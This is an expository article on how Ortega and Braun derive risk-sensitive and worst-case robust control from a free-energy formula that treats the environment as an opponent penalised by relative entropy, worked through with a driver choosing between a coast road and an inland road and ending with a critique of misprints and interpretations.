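# Risk-sensitive and worst-case robust control derived by treating the environment as a bounded-rational or perfectly rational opponent

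## Risk, model error and worst-case planning

Control theory deals with systems that a controller can influence but cannot fully predict, such as a boat in a gusty wind or a power station under a changing load. The textbook method is to choose the action with the best average result, but engineers often want more caution, for two different reasons. One designer has good statistics on the wind and prefers a steady passage to one that is quicker on average but occasionally very slow. Risk-sensitive control suits this designer because it penalises variability in the payoff as well as a low average. Another designer has only the statistics of a different harbour and doubts that they apply. Robust control suits this designer because it guards against a wrong model, and in its minimax form it plans for the worst that the environment could do. Both methods tend to keep the boat further from the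 rocks than averaging would, which raises the question of whether penalising variability and guarding against a wrong model are the same thing.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, argued that risk-sensitive and worst-case robust control are at least closely related. They derived both from one formula, in which the environment is an opponent that is penalized for every change it makes to the probabilities. The argument uses a little decision theory, game theory and information theory.

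### An agent acts and the environment responds

In the simplest case, an agent chooses an action x and the environment responds with y, which may be a gust of wind, a market price or another player's move. The payoff U(x, y) measures how good the pair is for the agent. The agent also has a reference model p0(y|x), which gives the probability it assigns to each response to each action before any opponent alters these probabilities.

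Suppose a driver can take an inland road, with a sure payoff of 6, or a coast road, with a payoff of 10 if it is dry and 0 if it floods. The driver's reference model puts the chance of a flood at 0.2. To compare the roads, the driver needs the coast road's certainty equivalent, which is the sure payoff the driver values as much as the uncertain one. The three classical choices are the average under the reference model, which is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, the minimum, which is 0, and the maximum, which is 10. The driver takes the coast road when using the average or the maximum, and the inland road when using the minimum.

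Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, tie the choice among average, minimum and maximum payoff to the aims of whatever is responding to the agent. Weather has no aims, so the average fits. An opponent whose payoff is always the exact opposite of the agent's will pick the response that minimizes the agent's payoff, while a partner with the same payoff will pick the one that maximizes it. Ortega and colleagues add that planning depends only on how a move affects the agent's payoff, not on who makes it, so a maximum can represent either the agent's own next action or a partner's help.

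Most real problems involve many moves, and planners draw them as trees with a branch for every action and every response. They calculate from the final payoffs at the tips back to the root, replacing each fork with a single number. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, compare three well-known rules for doing this. Expectimax takes the maximum at the agent's forks and the average at the environment's, and is the ordinary rule when the environment behaves randomly. Minimax takes the maximum at the agent's forks and the minimum at the opponent's, which suits chess. (The name comes from problems stated in costs, where the agent minimises the maximum loss. With payoffs the agent maximises the minimum, which some authors call "maximin".) Expectiminimax, which goes back to Donald Michie in 1966, uses the maximum, the minimum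 and the average.

Backgammon needs the mixed rule because it combines skill and chance. After White moves, Black rolls the dice and then chooses how to play the roll. To evaluate a move by looking one turn ahead, the planner finds the reply that is worst for White for each of the 21 different rolls, then averages the resulting values, weighting each by the probability of its roll. White picks the move with the highest average. The minimum is nested inside the average, but the two remain separate operations, and the rules of the game determine where each applies.

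The two operations also use the reference model very differently. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon listed a "max-min" rule beside the expected-value rule and pointed out that the max-min rule does not use probabilities. The driver who follows the max-min rule avoids the coast road when the chance of a flood is 0.2, and would still avoid it if the chance were one in a million.

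### Risk, ambiguity and the worst case

A roulette wheel is the standard example of risk, where the agent knows the probabilities. On a wheel with a single zero, a bet on red and a bet on one number both lose 1/37 of the stake on average, but the standard deviation is about one stake for red and nearly six for the single number. An agent that maximises expected payoff is indifferent between the two bets because, as Ortega and colleagues note, it considers only the mean payoff. A risk-averse agent prefers red because the payoff varies less, not because it doubts the wheel's probabilities.

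Ambiguity, unlike risk, is uncertainty about which probability model is right. A web page by Ortega, also titled *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, illustrates it with betting on horses. A bettor may have a probability for each horse, but how far to trust it depends on what the bettor knows about the horses, the riders and the track. People who do not fully trust their probabilities tend to spread their bets. According to the page, the same problem arises in dealing with another agent or running a very complex machine. Economists have distinguished risk from ambiguity since Frank Knight's work of 1921, and Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems of 1961 made the distinction famous. However, Ortega and colleagues caution that there is no widely agreed definition of ambiguity.

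A traveller who plans for the worst case leaves early enough to catch a flight even if the journey to the airport is the slowest possible. The traveller doesn't need to know the probability of each delay, but must decide which delays count as possible, probably including a closed motorway but not an earthquake. Every minimax controller similarly depends on a decision about which behaviours of the environment are admissible, and much of its reputation for excessive caution comes from admitting too many.

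A designer could take a middle course between trusting a model completely and ignoring its probabilities by keeping the reference model and asking how the controller would perform if the true probabilities were somewhat different. This requires a way to measure how much the true probabilities differ from the model's.

### The cost of shifting the odds

Ortega and Braun's measure is relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution p and a reference model p0, it is the sum of p log(p/p0) over all outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

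Take the flood again, and move its chance from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of a dry road falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so the relative entropy is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.277 − 0.173 ≈ 0.105 nats.

The shift lowers the coast road's average payoff from 8 to 6, the same as the inland road's. So a change of about a tenth of a nat is enough to make the driver indifferent between the two roads.

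The divergence is zero if the opponent leaves the odds alone. Raising the chance of a flood from 0.2 to 0.3 produces a divergence of only about 0.028 nats, roughly a quarter of that for a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, while making the flood certain produces ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. If the model instead puts the chance of a flood at 0.01, adding 0.2 produces about 0.46 nats, more than four times the divergence from the same addition at 0.2. The opponent can therefore make a bad outcome more likely with less divergence when the model already gives it a substantial probability. If the reference model gives an outcome probability zero, making it possible requires infinite divergence, so an opponent penalized by this measure cannot bring it about.

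Relative entropy changes when p and p0 are swapped (moving from 0.4 back to 0.2 gives about 0.092 nats), so it is not a distance in the usual sense. Other measures can also compare distributions, but Ortega and Braun choose relative entropy for a reason that comes from the theory of bounded rationality.

### Bounded rationality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational agent as having complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve whatever optimisation problem results. Simon wanted a notion of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power that real organisms have. His later dictionary entry, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the limits of the decision-maker's knowledge and computational capacity.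 His 1955 paper gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the first that is good enough. Simon also tried the idea on chess. Sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but by looking for clearly won positions he could cut the lines he examined to fewer than 100.

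In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) point out that an agent that adds the cost of thinking to its optimisation problem faces a harder problem than the perfectly rational agent does. That harder problem has its own cost of thinking, and so on without end. In their example, an antelope that considered every escape path would probably be eaten before it had finished. They avoid this regress by supposing that the agent does not reason about its limits at all. It searches until its resources run out, and an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off.

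In that description the agent starts with a default distribution over its actions, and deliberation shifts probability towards better ones. The shift is penalised in proportion to the relative entropy between the new distribution and the default. For a perfectly rational agent, this penalty is negligible. This notion of bounded rationality is narrower than Simon's because it represents limits on time, memory, attention and knowledge with a single exchange rate between nats and payoff. Ortega and colleagues call this simplification their central assumption.

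### The claim of 2011

Applying the same description to the environment connects bounded rationality with cautious control. The environment also starts from a default, the agent's reference model p0, and incurs a penalty for moving away from it, but it moves towards responses that give the agent a low payoff. In the driver's problem, an opponent who raises the chance of a flood to 0.4 lowers the average payoff of the coast road by 2 units. At 10 units of payoff per nat, the penalty for this shift is about 1.05 units, so the shift is worth making. At 30 units per nat, the penalty is more than 3 units, and the opponent would do better with a smaller shift.

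Ortega and Braun claim that, for a perfectly rational agent, the type of controller depends only on how heavily the imagined opponent is penalised for moving the odds away from the reference model. If the penalty is infinite, the odds don't change and the agent maximises its average payoff. If it is finite, the agent's best plan is the risk-averse form of risk-sensitive control. As the penalty falls to zero, the opponent becomes perfectly rational and the plan becomes minimax.

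There are good reasons to find this surprising. Risk-averse control relies on the reference model to estimate the spread, whereas minimax uses no probabilities, so it is hard to see at first how gradually changing one could produce the other. The motives also differ. Distaste for variability is a preference, so more data on the wind would not remove it, whereas doubt about a model is a matter of belief and should shrink with data. Finally, the roulette player who prefers red has no opponent, real or suspected.

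Control theorists already knew that the two methods were connected. The 2011 paper acknowledges this and cites Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard's book on H-infinity control, a form of worst-case design. Its contribution is to give both methods a common starting point. Earlier work on risk-sensitive control typically assumed the criterion the controller optimises, whereas Ortega and Braun derive it from the information cost.

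## One formula for averaging, caution and the worst case

The driver's coast road, action A, yields 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 if it floods. The inland road, action B, always yields 6. In Ortega and Braun's formula, the parameter β sets the opponent's penalty for changing the odds. As β falls from plus infinity to minus infinity, the certainty equivalent of A falls from 10 to 0, passing through the plain average of 8 at β = 0. The driver switches from A to B near β = −0.19, where the certainty equivalent of A falls below 6.

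### The free energy functional

Fix one action, and write y for the environment's response, U(y) for the payoff and p0(y) for the reference model. The free energy functional gives a score to every distribution p that might replace p0:

F[p] = Σ p(y) U(y) − (1/β) Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p0(y)).

The first sum is the average payoff under p, and the second is the relative entropy of p from p0. The factor 1/β converts nats into units of payoff. When β is negative, the relative entropy term raises F. At β = −0.2, for instance, F is the average payoff plus 5 units for every nat, so an opponent who wants a low F must weigh the harm it does to the agent against that increase. When β is positive, the term lowers F, which suits a decision-maker who wants a high F. The value of β depends on the payoff scale. If the driver doubled every payoff, β = −0.1 would have the effect that −0.2 has now.

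The name "free energy" comes from physics, where it means the part of a system's energy that can do work. Ortega and colleagues point out that F strictly corresponds to the negative of a free energy difference, because payoff is negative energy.

The logarithm follows from three conditions that Ortega and Braun, in their paper on thermodynamics, place on the cost of narrowing an uncertain event to a more specific one. The cost must depend only on the probability of the narrower event given the wider one, the costs of successive steps must add up, and the cost must either always rise or always fall as the probability rises. Narrowing eight equally likely cases to one takes three halvings, so it must cost three times as much as a single halving. Only a logarithm meets these conditions for every probability, so the cost is −(1/β) ln p, where β is a free constant. Changing the probability of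 y from p0(y) to p(y) then changes the cost by −(1/β) ln(p(y)/p0(y)), and the average of this change under p is the information term in F. The sign of the constant distinguishes a helper from an adversary. In the longer version of their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun define an adversarial agent as one that gives more probability to outcomes with less utility, which makes the constant negative.

### The opponent's best odds

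Take action A at β = −0.2, and let q be the chance of a flood that the opponent chooses. The score is

F(q) = 10(1 − q) + 5 [q ln(q/0.2) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.8)].

If the opponent leaves the odds alone, F is 8. If it makes the flood certain, the average payoff drops to 0, but the charge is 5 × 1.61 = 8.05, so the opponent does slightly worse than by doing nothing. The best choice lies in between. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives

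ln[(q/(1 − q)) / (0.2/0.8)] = 10/5 = 2,

so the opponent multiplies the odds of a flood by e², or about 7.4. They rise from 1 to 4 against up to about 1.85 to 1 on, which is a probability of 0.65. The average payoff is now 3.51, the charge is 2.37, and F is 5.88.

The same calculation works for any set of responses. The probabilities have to add up to one, so at the solution the derivative of F must be the same for every response, which means that U(y) − (1/β) ln(p(y)/p0(y)) is constant. Solving for p gives the tilted distribution

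p*(y) = p0(y) exp(βU(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(y) exp(βU(y)).

The tilt multiplies the odds of one response against another by e raised to β times the difference in their payoffs. A negative β therefore shifts probability towards responses that are bad for the agent, and a positive β shifts it towards good ones. A response with probability zero under p0 still has probability zero after the tilt.

Putting p* back into F gives the certainty equivalent:

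V = (1/β) ln Z = (1/β) ln Σ p0(y) exp(βU(y)).

For A at β = −0.2, Z is 0.8e⁻² + 0.2 = 0.308, its logarithm is −1.177, and dividing by −0.2 gives 5.88 again. B has only one possible payoff, which the opponent cannot change, so Z is exp(6β) and V is 6 for any β.

The same number can be derived by a much older method that involves no opponent. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) starts from an exponential utility function, u(t) = (1/b)(1 − e^(−bt)). If b is positive, each extra unit of payoff adds less satisfaction than the one before. With b = 0.2, a payoff of 10 has utility 4.32 and a payoff of 0 has utility 0, so the average utility of A is 3.46. A sure payoff of 5.88 has the same utility. The parameter b is −β, and this opposite sign is common in the literature, where V is usually called the entropic risk measure. *Robust Markov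 Decision Processes* (2026) also uses a positive parameter for risk aversion, whereas *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the same sign as Ortega and Braun, so large positive values encourage riskier behaviour.

### Why the sign of β decides between maximum and minimum

A zero derivative does not reveal whether p* gives the highest score or the lowest. A short rearrangement settles the question, and it also proves the result without calculus. Taking logarithms in the definition of p* gives

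U(y) = (1/β) ln Z + (1/β) ln(p*(y)/p0(y)).

Substitute this for U(y) in the functional. The terms in p0 cancel, and for every distribution p with a finite charge

F[p] = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p*(y)).

The last sum is the relative entropy of p from the tilted distribution p*. It is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, so Σ p ln(p*/p) ≤ Σ (p* − p) ≤ 0. It is zero only when p = p*. So if β is positive, V is the maximum and only p* attains it. If β is negative, the last term changes sign and V becomes the minimum, again attained only by p*.

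The example confirms this. At β = −0.2, the relative entropy of the driver's original odds from the tilted odds is 0.423 nats. Adding 5 × 0.423 to 5.88 gives 8.00, the score for leaving the odds alone.

*Information on trajectories* (2026) states the identity in this exact form, with the relative entropy from the tilted distribution as the remainder. Most authors quote only the resulting maximum or minimum, which they call the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives both versions and credits the formula to a 1975 paper. Ortega and colleagues make the same point using the curvature of F, which is concave in p when the parameter is positive and convex when it is negative. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) concludes that, in control, the choice between maximising and minimising determines the attitude to risk.

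None of this requires a finite list of responses. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) gives the formula for a very wide class of spaces, including the real line, and for functions bounded on at least one side. Again, only the tilted distribution attains the extreme value. The average of exp(βU) must be finite. If payoffs can fall without limit and β is negative, that average may be infinite, and then the certainty equivalent is minus infinity. This problem arises in linear systems with Gaussian noise.

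### The three limits

Let m be the lowest payoff to which the reference model gives positive probability, and let P be that probability. For negative β, no factor exp(βU(y)) is larger than exp(βm), so Z is at most exp(βm). The worst responses alone contribute P exp(βm), so Z is at least that. Taking logarithms and dividing by β, which reverses the inequalities because β is negative, gives

m ≤ V ≤ m + ln(1/P)/|β|.

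As β goes to minus infinity, the extra term on the right vanishes and V approaches m, the worst payoff. The upper bound is the score of the plan that makes the worst outcome certain, which takes ln(1/P) nats with a penalty of 1/|β| per nat. V can't be higher than this score because the opponent can always choose that plan. For action A the bound is 1.61/|β|. At β = −1 the opponent nearly follows this plan, and V agrees with the bound to three decimal places.

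The same argument, applied to the best payoff, shows that V tends to that payoff as β goes to plus infinity. For A, V lies between 10 − 0.22/β and 10.

Both limits are taken only over payoffs that have positive probability, a condition that a formula such as "min U" may not show. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves the two limits in this form and gives an example in which one strategy earns a payoff of 1 with probability one. The rules also allow a play that earns 0, but it has probability zero, so even the most pessimistic limit is 1. A worst-case planner who considered every play the rules allow would value the strategy at 0. The reference model therefore still affects the limits, because it determines which responses are admissible.

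A finite β gives a rare disaster less weight than a likely one. If the chance of a flood were one in a million, the coast road would be worth 9.98 at β = −1, and the driver would take it. The driver would switch to the inland road only when β fell to about −2.3. Any positive probability of a flood, however small, leads the driver to choose the inland road if β is sufficiently negative.

The tilted distribution equals p0 at β = 0 and concentrates on the best or worst responses as β goes to ±∞. Ortega and colleagues describe the limiting distribution as uniform over those responses, which is true only if p0 makes them equally likely. Tilting doesn't change the odds between responses with equal payoffs, so tied responses keep the relative probabilities they had under p0. The certainty equivalent is the same whether or not those probabilities are equal.

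At β = 0 the formula gives 0/0, so V has to be found as a limit. V equals K(β)/β, where K(β) = ln Z. Since K is zero at β = 0, V tends to the slope of K there as β approaches 0. The slope at any β is Σ p*(y) U(y), the average payoff under the tilted distribution. At β = 0 the tilted distribution is p0, so the limit is the ordinary average payoff.

### The mean and half the variance

The next derivative of K brings in the spread of the payoff. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proves that the second derivative is the variance of the payoff under the tilted distribution. At β = 0 this is the variance under the reference model. So K(β) is approximately β times the mean plus β²/2 times the variance, and dividing by β gives

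V ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance.

When β is negative, the agent subtracts a share of the variance from the mean, which is the usual description of risk aversion. When β is positive, it adds a share of the variance to the mean.

For A the mean is 8 and the variance is 16, so the approximation is 8 + 8β. At β = −0.01 the approximation and the exact formula both give 7.92. At −0.1 the approximation gives 7.20 and the exact value is 7.05. At −0.2 it gives 6.40 against 5.88, an error large enough to change the decision, because a driver who relied on the approximation would keep to the coast road until β reached −0.25. At −2 the approximation gives −8, so the driver would choose a certain payoff of 0 over A, even though A's payoff is never below 0.

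The approximation fails because it leaves out the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Compare A with an action that yields 16 with probability 0.2 and 6 with probability 0.8. It has the same mean of 8 and variance of 16, but its rare outcome is unusually good, while A's is unusually bad. At β = −0.2 it is worth 6.95, more than one unit above A. Ortega and colleagues list this sensitivity to all moments of the payoff among the differences between free energy and expected utility. Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, likewise treat the mean–variance trade-off as a separate notion of risk, which follows from the exponential one by a Taylor expansion but lacks its full robustness to changes in the probabilities.

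The exact certainty equivalent V rises steadily from the worst payoff to the best as β increases. Its slope, found by differentiating K(β)/β, is the relative entropy of the tilted distribution from p0, divided by β², which can't be negative. For A at β = −0.2, the slope is 0.474/0.04, or about 11.9, so lowering β by 0.01 reduces the value by about 0.12. Since B stays at 6, the driver switches at exactly one β, −0.190, where the opponent has raised the chance of a flood to about 0.63.

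The table breaks down the calculation for action A. The information term is −1/β times the relative entropy, and the certainty equivalent is the sum of the two columns before it, apart from rounding.

| β | Chance of a zero payoff after the tilt | Average payoff after the tilt | Information term | Certainty equivalent of A | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.08 | 9.16 | −0.51 | 8.65 | A |
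| 0 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 | A |
| −0.1 | 0.40 | 5.95 | +1.09 | 7.05 | A |
| −0.2 | 0.65 | 3.51 | +2.37 | 5.88 | B |
| −1 | 0.9998 | 0.00 | +1.61 | 1.61 | B |
| −∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

In the row for −0.1, A pays 5.95 on average after the tilt, which is less than B pays. A is still the better action because its certainty equivalent adds the opponent's charge to that average. The driver never receives this charge as money. It is included because odds far from the reference model count for less as a threat than odds close to it.

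### The model with two moves

So far the action has been fixed. In the 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun let the agent choose it, and they treat the agent's choice in the same way as the environment's response. The agent starts with default probabilities p0(x1) for its actions and receives the response x2 with reference probability p0(x2|x1). There is one payoff U(x1) for the action and another, U(x2|x1), for the response. The agent has its own parameter α, and the environment has β. (Their symbols for these two are λ and μ, and in their text α and β stand for the reciprocals, the amounts of payoff per nat.) The functional for both moves is

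Σ p(x1) { U(x1) − (1/α) ln(p(x1)/p0(x1)) + Σ p(x2|x1) [U(x2|x1) − (1/β) ln(p(x2|x1)/p0(x2|x1))] }.

The environment moves second, so its part sits inside the agent's and has a separate solution for each action. That solution is the certainty equivalent V(x1), with p0(x2|x1) as the reference model. Once V(x1) replaces the inner sum, what remains is a free energy functional for the agent alone, with payoff U(x1) + V(x1) and parameter α. The agent therefore chooses its action with probability

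p(x1) proportional to p0(x1) exp(α[U(x1) + V(x1)]).

Problems with many steps repeat this replacement from the last move back to the first.

For the driver, let U(x1) be zero and let the two roads have equal default probabilities. At β = −0.1 the coast road is worth about 1.05 more than the inland road. A driver with α = 1 takes it 74 per cent of the time, and one with α = 10 almost always takes it. At β = −0.2 the inland road is better by only 0.12. A driver with α = 1 still takes the coast road 47 per cent of the time, and one with α = 10 takes it 24 per cent of the time. The driver is certain to take the better road, however small the difference, only as α goes to infinity.

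Ortega and Braun single out four combinations of the two parameters.

A risk-seeking, bounded rational agent has positive α and β. It treats the environment's move as if it were its own, which is very optimistic. If α = β, the formula doesn't distinguish between the two moves, because the probability of each pair is proportional to its default probability times exp(αU), where U is the total payoff. A driver with α = β = 0.1 plans as if the chance of a flood were 0.08 and takes the coast road 57 per cent of the time. The optimism would matter more if the inland road gave a payoff of 8.5. The driver would then still favour the coast road, because he values it at 8.65 even though its average payoff is 8.

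As α goes to infinity and β goes to zero, the agent becomes perfectly rational and risk-neutral. This is the standard optimal controller, and it takes the coast road.

If α is infinite and β is negative but finite, the agent is perfectly rational and risk-averse. Like a risk-sensitive controller, it picks the action with the highest certainty equivalent. At β = −0.1 the driver still prefers the coast road, whose certainty equivalent is 7.05, but by β = −0.2 the driver has switched to the inland road. Ortega and Braun add that the agent might also be described as facing an adversary with bounded rationality β, a reading that depends on what rationality means for an environment.

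In the robust case, α goes to plus infinity and β to minus infinity. This gives the minimax rule, with responses limited to those that have positive probability under the reference model. Under this rule, the driver takes the inland road.

The formula also covers a bounded agent in a hostile environment, with α finite and β negative, though this case is not on the list. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) later used the whole range of both parameters. Its second parameter tilts the agent's beliefs about unknown transition probabilities, but not the random outcomes within each model. With α infinite, the planner uses its Bayesian beliefs unchanged as β goes to zero and becomes a robust planner as β goes to minus infinity.

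### Three misprints in the 2011 paper

This derivation differs from the published text in three places because of misprints in the text, which also appear in the longer version. The misprints don't affect the conclusions, but each could lead a careful reader to the wrong rule.

The most serious error is the sign of the variance, which should be a plus. Ortega and Braun print the approximation as E[U] − (μ/2)VAR[U], where μ is the parameter β. For a risk-averse agent μ is negative, so the printed formula adds variance to the average. At −0.2 it would value action A at 9.6, and a risk-averse agent would value the coast road more than a risk-neutral one does. In the sentence after the formula, they describe the agent as subtracting variability from the expected utility, which is what a plus sign gives when μ is negative.

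Ortega and Braun also write the environment's part of the problem as a maximisation for every value of β, which is right only when β is positive. When β is negative, F is convex and has its maximum at an extreme, far from the tilted distribution. For A at β = −0.2, the maximum is where the opponent rules out the flood. The score there is 10 + 5 ln(1/0.8), or 11.12, which is more than any payoff A can produce. The printed solution, p*, is the minimum. In the longer version, they introduce the two parameters as Lagrange multipliers for upper limits on relative entropy, which may explain the error. A maximisation under an upper limit never produces a negative multiplier, so the adversarial case has to start from a minimisation.

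The last misprint is in the minimax rule, which appears as arg max over x1 of arg min over x2 of U(x2|x1). The expression "arg min" stands for the response that produces the lowest payoff, and for the coast road that response is a flood. The agent can't maximise over floods. It needs the payoff that the flood brings, so the rule should read

x1* = arg max over x1 of min over x2 of U(x2|x1).

Later papers correct some of this. Ortega and Braun's paper on sequential decisions says that the tilted distribution "extremizes" the functional, which covers both signs of β. Grau-Moya and colleagues write separate formulas, a maximum for positive β and a minimum for negative β, and combine them with an operator "ext" that stands for whichever applies. The summary of the paper on thermodynamics gives Z correctly but still has a maximisation, and one of the paper's corollaries leaves p0 out of Z. Without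 p0, the value of A would be (1/β) ln(e^(10β) + 1), which grows without bound as β approaches zero from above instead of approaching the average payoff.

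## In what sense the environment is a rational opponent

When β is negative, the formula values the coast road as if an opponent were trying to flood it, even though weather has no aims. Ortega and Braun proposed this opponent in 2011 as one possible interpretation of their equations. They assumed that the opponent's interests are exactly opposed to the agent's, that it starts from the agent's own model p0, that it moves after seeing the agent's action, and that relative entropy measures its effort. Changing any one of these assumptions can change the driver's best plan.

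### Opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The opponent in the formula minimises the agent's average payoff plus a penalty of 1/|β| per nat, so the game is zero-sum only if the opponent's penalty counts as a gain for the agent, as it does in the certainty equivalent.

Adding the opponent's penalty to the driver's payoff would be a mistake if the opponent were real. Suppose a saboteur can open a sluice above the coast road, at a penalty to himself of 10 units per nat (β = −0.1). He raises the chance of a flood from 0.20 to 0.40, and the coast road then yields 5.95 on average. The driver should take the inland road, which yields 6, because the driver gains nothing from the saboteur's penalty. The formula includes that penalty and values the coast road at 7.05, so a driver who follows it takes the coast road. A driver who knows how the saboteur will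 respond switches to the inland road when β falls to about −0.098, while one who follows the formula doesn't switch until −0.190. Including the penalty makes more sense if the opponent only represents the driver's distrust of the model.

### The agent's model as the starting point

The opponent in the formula starts from p0, but the agent may have misjudged a real adversary's habits. If the opponent started from even odds of a flood, the coast road would be worth 2.83 at β = −0.2 instead of 5.88. Even with β at zero, the road would be worth only 5, so the driver would avoid it.

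Quantal response equilibrium is a model from game theory that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's average payoff), given the other player's probabilities. The parameter λ measures rationality. A player with λ = 0 picks each action with equal probability, and a player with a very large λ almost always picks the best reply. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities follow this rule given the other's.

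In their paper on thermodynamics, Ortega and Braun say that quantal response equilibrium is probably the closest relative of their approach, and describe it as the special case in which all default probabilities are equal. They regard the separate default as an advance, because without it the certainty equivalent would not pass through the average under the agent's own model. The driver's problem supports their view, because in a quantal response equilibrium an opponent who wants floods would flood the coast road at least half the time, however rare floods are in the driver's records.

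However, quantal response equilibrium is a special case only in its choice rule. Its players move at the same time and respond to each other's probabilities, whereas the opponent in the two-move formula responds to the action itself. Also, neither player in the equilibrium counts the other's effort as a gain.

### The order of moves

Matching pennies shows how much the order matters. The agent and the opponent each show one side of a coin. The agent wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. The reference model gives the opponent's two sides equal probability.

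If the opponent sees the agent's coin first, either side has the certainty equivalent (1/β) ln cosh β. This is −0.43 at β = −1 and approaches −1 as the opponent becomes perfectly rational. Tossing the coin doesn't help the agent, because the opponent sees how it lands. If both show their coins at once, an agent that tosses a fair coin gets 0 on average whatever the opponent does. The opponent would spend effort on changing its odds and gain nothing, so it leaves them alone, and the value is 0 for every β. (Quantal response equilibrium also has both players choosing each side half the time, for every λ.)

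Ortega and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent moves first. This assumption is pessimistic for a helmsman, because it implies that each gust depends on where the rudder already is.

The assumption that the opponent sees the driver's choice also affects whether the driver gains by choosing at random. Suppose instead that the opponent knows how often the driver takes each road, but must set the odds of a flood before learning which road the driver has taken today. At β = −0.2, always taking the coast road is worth 5.88 and always taking the inland road is worth 6. Taking the coast road with probability 0.49 is worth more, 6.52, because the opponent puts effort into flooding a road that the driver uses only about half the time. When the opponent sees the driver's choice, a mixture is never worth more than the better road. The random choices of an agent with finite α in the two-move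 model therefore result from its limited deliberation and do not protect it from this opponent.

### The logarithmic cost

Relative entropy enters the formula because Ortega and Braun's three conditions on the cost of narrowing an uncertain event lead to a logarithm. Let f(p) be the cost of narrowing to an event of probability p. Narrowing first to p and then to a fraction q of what remains has the same result as narrowing to pq in one step, so the costs must satisfy

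f(pq) = f(p) + f(q).

If we write p as e^(−t) and the cost as a function g of t, the equation becomes g(s + t) = g(s) + g(t). Multiplying t by any positive rational number must then multiply the cost by the same number. Because g is monotonic, this also holds for irrational numbers. So g(t) is a constant times t, and f(p) is a constant times −ln p.

The most questionable condition is that the cost depends only on probability. Opening a sluice and making it rain could be equally improbable but not equally difficult. The additivity condition also rules out an opponent who tires, or who finds the second step easier after taking the first.

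The sign of the cost is a further difficulty, because Ortega and Braun define the cost of a transformation as positive, but −(1/β) ln p is negative when β is negative. The negative sign makes sense if the opponent's effort counts as a credit to the agent, which is the same assumption that makes the game zero-sum. The 2011 paper avoids the problem by stating its conditions for utility instead of cost, but it defines the adversary as hostile, so the hostility is an assumption of the derivation, not a result.

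### Effort as a search

Ortega and colleagues also interpret the logarithm in terms of random search. If each draw hits a target with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average, so a cost proportional to −ln p is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

An opponent can produce the tilted odds with such a search by rejection sampling. It draws a response y from p0 and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(y) − m]), where m is the worst payoff, or else draws again. On the coast road with β = −0.2, it accepts every flood and accepts a dry road with probability e⁻², or 0.135. Each draw therefore ends the search with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.308, and the search takes 3.2 draws on average. The accepted response is a flood with probability 0.2/0.308 = 0.65, which matches the tilted distribution.

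At β = −0.1 the search takes 2.0 draws on average. A perfectly rational opponent accepts only floods and needs 5 draws on average, the maximum for any β. Such an opponent needs few draws when the worst outcome is already likely under p0, but it would need a million on average if the chance of a flood were one in a million. The number of possible responses does not in itself affect the average. Dividing "dry" into a hundred kinds of dry weather with the same payoff would leave the average at 3.2.

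The certainty equivalent equals the worst payoff plus 1/|β| times the logarithm of the expected number of draws in this search. Between two roads with the same worst payoff and β, the one for which the opponent is expected to need more draws is therefore worth more. For the coast road at β = −0.2, the certainty equivalent is 0 + 5 × ln 3.24 = 5.88.

However, the relative entropy in the functional differs from the logarithm of the number of draws. At β = −0.2 the relative entropy is 0.47 nats and the logarithm is 1.18. The difference of about 0.70 is |β| times the amount by which the driver's average payoff against this opponent exceeds the worst payoff. The two are equal only when the opponent is perfectly rational, where both are ln 5. The opponent also needs to know the worst payoff before it starts, because its acceptance rule depends on that payoff.

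### Does β count samples?

In a different account, β is itself the number of samples, where an agent keeps the best of β samples or an opponent keeps the worst of |β|. In their paper on sequential decisions, Ortega and Braun support this with a theorem that, for positive integer β, the difference between the tilted distribution and the distribution of the best of β samples shrinks exponentially as β grows.

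The theorem is much weaker than the account it supports. Both distributions concentrate on the best option at exponential rates, so the difference between them must also vanish exponentially. It would still do so if the agent took the best of 1,000β samples.

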